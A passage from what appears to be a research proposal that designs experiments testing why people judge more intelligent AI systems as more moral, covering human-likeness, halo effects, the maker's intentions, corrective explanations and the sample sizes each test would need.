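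In the human-likeness model's example based on Study 1b, a machine that did not seem human at first gained 1.11 points on the moral rating. If a face and voice put human-likeness at 0.5 from the start, and higher intelligence raised it to 0.8, the moral rating would rise by 0.65 points, from 3.21 to 3.86. The model predicts this smaller gain only if intelligence adds less human-likeness to a machine that already seems human, so researchers would need to measure how human each version seems.

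These experiments would also need to measure how much people like the machine overall, because a face can make it more or less appealing. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites one experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, and another in which human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust in robots. But people judge the decisions of creepy robots more harshly, so a pleasant face and an unsettling one could give opposite results even if both made the machine seem equally human.

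Experiments need to vary human-likeness as well as measure it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people saw warmer language models as more human-like, and the ones that seemed most human were both capable and kind. If kindness makes a machine seem human, people may rate OmegaAI as human-like because they have already decided it is kind.

A recent experiment comes close to Test 3, although it did not directly vary human-likeness or general intelligence. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For one group, the assistant only summarised the post. For the other, it also labelled the post's topic and checked its facts. About half the participants in each group also saw a short reason for the assistant's output. Participants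 then rated the assistant's intelligence, how much it seemed like a person, and three kinds of trustworthiness: ability, integrity (being honest and principled) and benevolence (having the user's interests in mind).

People who thought the assistant more intelligent also rated it higher on integrity (a standardised coefficient of 0.493) and benevolence (0.364), with its human-likeness held constant. Human-likeness was separately associated with benevolence (0.335) but not with integrity (0.071). People who thought the assistant more intelligent also found it more human-like (0.393), so intelligence had an indirect association with benevolence, through human-likeness, of about 0.13 (0.393 × 0.335), roughly a quarter of the total. For integrity, the indirect association was only about 0.03.

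These associations suggest that seeming more human could partly explain why an intelligent machine seems to care about people, but could explain little of why it seems honest. The average ratings fit this pattern. Participants rated the assistant only 2.61 out of 7 for seeming like a person but 4.81 for integrity, so people can consider a machine fairly honest while hardly seeing it as human. Test 3 should therefore measure honesty and concern for others separately.

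Mao and colleagues caution that participants gave all these ratings in one survey, so the associations can't show what caused what. The experiment could test the causal effect of offering three functions, which made the assistant seem more versatile but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent, honest or benevolent. Because it hardly changed perceived intelligence, it can't show much about what people infer from intelligence. Test 3 would therefore need descriptions or demonstrations at least as convincing as those that Myers and Everett used.

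### Test 4: the same people judging humans and machines

If anthropomorphic bias is the right explanation, people who associate intelligence with morality more strongly in humans should also infer morality from intelligence more strongly in OmegaAI. Everett's archived data can't test this, because each participant judged either Tom or OmegaAI, not both.

In Test 4, each participant would judge several people and several machines with different levels of intelligence. Researchers could calculate how much intelligence raises each participant's moral ratings of humans and of machines separately. Judging humans first might bring human comparisons to mind, so half the participants would start with the machines. A week between the two sets of ratings would make it harder for participants to copy their earlier answers.

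A correlation between the two effects would not be enough to show anthropomorphic bias. Some people may be more prone to halo effects, or more likely to guess what an experiment is about, and either tendency would affect their ratings of both humans and machines. The same participants should also rate agents with the unrelated good quality from Test 2, to estimate how far their general impressions influence their moral ratings. If anthropomorphic bias is the explanation, the correlation should remain after controlling for this influence.

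An experiment that changed people's beliefs about humans would provide stronger evidence. Research on whether intelligent people behave better is mixed, so researchers could write two accurate summaries with different emphases. One group could read that people with better verbal ability give more to charity, and another that highly intelligent people tend to endorse care and equality less strongly. Neither summary would mention AI. If the charity summary strengthened the inference about OmegaAI, the belief about humans must have played some part in it. A halo effect would produce that difference only if the summaries also changed how good participants thought intelligence was in general, which the researchers could check by asking them. The researchers should tell participants afterwards that they read only part of the evidence.

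### Test 5: changing the maker's intentions

In Test 5, OmegaAI would come from a hospital charity or from a gang that defrauds pensioners, and would be either very intelligent or very unintelligent. Some participants would learn nothing about its maker, as in Myers and Everett's experiments.

If participants expect intelligent AI to be moral because they assume its makers mean well, greater intelligence should raise the moral rating of a machine built by a charity and lower that of one built by a gang. Participants told nothing about the maker should give ratings similar to those of the charity group. If the halo effect is responsible, the gang's machine would start with a lower rating, but greater intelligence would still raise it.

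A fall would not completely rule out anthropomorphic bias, because people may also think that intelligence makes a human criminal worse and could apply that belief to a criminal's machine. To test this, researchers could tell some participants that the charity or the gang had employed Tom, then compare how intelligence affects his rating and OmegaAI's. If intelligence made only the gang's machine seem less moral, participants would probably be thinking about who gives a machine its goals.

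The maker's intentions can also change how much of a mind a machine seems to have. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite a study in which people thought robots with good intentions had more capacity for feeling than those with bad or neutral ones. In another, people thought robots built for social purposes had more feelings than those built for economic purposes. A charity's machine might therefore seem more human, as well as directed toward better ends, so Test 5 should also measure human-likeness.

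Researchers could also vary how much control the makers have. In one version, the charity's engineers would choose and check OmegaAI's goals. In the other, its new abilities would have surprised them, as in the pilots. Confidence in the makers should have less effect on how moral people expect OmegaAI to be when the makers have lost control.

### Test 6: corrections

A correction should weaken the inference from intelligence to morality only if it interferes with the cause of that inference, so corrections can test the explanations. Three would be useful: having people judge OmegaAI's character separately from its intelligence, removing human-like cues, and explaining how OmegaAI gets its goals.

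An experiment that separates the judgements would need to give participants some evidence about OmegaAI's conduct. They could read a record of ten decisions, such as admitting or hiding a serious mistake. Half would rate OmegaAI's morality before seeing its intelligence test results, and half afterwards. If the results changed the second group's ratings of the same conduct, the effect would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo.

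The first group could then see the test results and revise their ratings. People who believe that intelligence is evidence of good character would have a reason to raise their ratings, while people affected only by a halo would have less reason, because they had already judged the conduct separately. A good impression could still influence the revised ratings, though.

The two groups may still interpret the same record differently. Myers and Everett cite experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues in which a robot's competence changed how moral its decisions seemed. People may blame a brilliant machine for a mistake they would excuse in an incompetent one. Using simple decisions with obvious consequences would reduce this problem.

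Myers and Everett also propose an experiment that varies both intelligence and morality. If people think a machine needs intelligence to be moral, but that intelligence isn't enough, then its intelligence should affect their moral judgments of it when it behaves well and make little difference when it behaves badly.

If people infer that OmegaAI is moral by comparing it with a human, removing human-like cues should weaken the inference. OmegaAI has few such cues, but researchers could replace its name with a model number and describe its "score on problem-solving tests" instead of its "intelligence". They should also check that the new wording makes the AI seem less human. Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed how anthropomorphically people talked about AI, without a matching change in how human they said it seemed or how much they trusted it.

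Explaining where a machine's goals come from would address the false belief more directly. One group might read that engineers can train equally capable systems to pursue very different goals, and that the description of OmegaAI doesn't include its goal. Another group would read an equally long explanation of OmegaAI's chips. The explanation of goals should weaken an anthropomorphic bias but not a halo effect.

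The explanation should not praise OmegaAI's safety training, because praise would give participants a good reason to raise its moral rating. Researchers should also check that participants understood the explanation. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants who saw the assistant's reasons later said it had given none. The reasons did not reliably change any of the six ratings, although there was weak evidence that they made the assistant seem more benevolent. They explained the assistant's answers, not its training, so the result doesn't show that an explanation of training would fail. Giving any explanation may make a machine seem more considerate, so the comparison group also needs one.

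General knowledge about AI may not be enough to correct the inference. Mao and colleagues gave 270 participants a 17-question test, more demanding than the quiz Myers and Everett used. They checked whether knowledge changed any of ten relationships in their model, including those between seeming intelligent and seeming honest or benevolent. After correcting for the number of checks, they found that knowledge reliably changed only one, as knowledgeable people responded more strongly to the difference between one function and three. A study of this size could easily have missed smaller differences, but it found no evidence that knowing more about AI makes people separate a machine's intelligence from its character.

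### How many participants the tests need

Several of these experiments test whether intelligence has a smaller effect in one group than in another. Detecting such a difference takes far more participants than detecting the effect itself, because the estimate for each group is uncertain and the two uncertainties add up.

In Study 1a, intelligence raised OmegaAI's moral rating by d = 0.76. Suppose that a correction cuts this in half, to 0.38, leaving a difference of 0.38 between the corrected and uncorrected groups. Each group needs a high-intelligence and a low-intelligence condition, which makes four cells. The number of people needed in each cell is approximately

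n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.38² = 217.

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The total is about 870 people.

Myers and Everett had about 324 people in the relevant part of Study 1a, or about 81 per cell, which gave them only about a 40% chance of detecting such a difference between OmegaAI and Tom. For an 80% chance with that sample, the two effects would have needed to differ by about 0.62, making one more than four-fifths smaller than the other. Myers and Everett had planned the sample for the whole study, including the descriptions of morality, around a different comparison.

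Detecting a smaller difference requires a much larger sample. If the correction reduced the effect by only a quarter, a difference of 0.19, researchers would need about 870 people in each cell, or almost 3,500 in all.

Test 1 would be the most expensive because it has 14 cells, one for each combination of seven kinds of agent and two levels of intelligence. Comparing each of the other six agents with the human gives six chances of a false positive, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by six raises the requirement to about 335 people per cell, or roughly 4,700 in total. Starting with only a human, a chatbot and a chess engine would be more practical.

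Test 4 could use fewer people, because each person would provide both measures. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the effects of intelligence on ratings of humans and machines takes about 85 people. But an effect calculated from a few ratings contains a lot of random error, which weakens the observed correlation. If a true correlation of 0.4 appeared as 0.2, researchers would need about 194 people. Changing participants' belief about humans would take a larger sample, similar to the one needed for a correction.

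Test 2 would cost the least to run. If the unrelated quality had half the effect of intelligence on moral ratings, a simple comparison between people who read about the quality and people who didn't would need about 110 people in each group. However, a non-significant result would not rule out a halo effect. Researchers should decide in advance what size of effect they would consider negligible, and ruling out anything larger may take many more people.

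Paying participants would not be a serious obstacle. Myers and Everett paid 75 pence per person in most of their studies. With the same share of exclusions, an experiment that needs 870 usable responses would require about 1,000 participants. Paying them at that rate would cost about £750, before the recruitment website's fees.

Researchers could also combine several tests by borrowing the method of Ladak, Harris and Anthis, whose participants repeatedly chose between two artificial beings with randomly varied features. Participants would instead choose the more moral of two machines that differ in intelligence, human-likeness, maker and an unrelated good quality. This would efficiently show how much each feature affects moral judgements on its own. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another would still need a large sample, and side-by-side comparison might make people contrast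 ability with warmth.

If money is limited, Test 2 should come first, since it would show whether an unrelated good quality can raise a machine's moral rating. If the rating didn't change even though people liked OmegaAI more, Test 3 would be the best next step. Only Tests 1 and 3 can separate the two versions of anthropomorphic bias, and Test 3 needs about a fifth as many people as the full version of Test 1.
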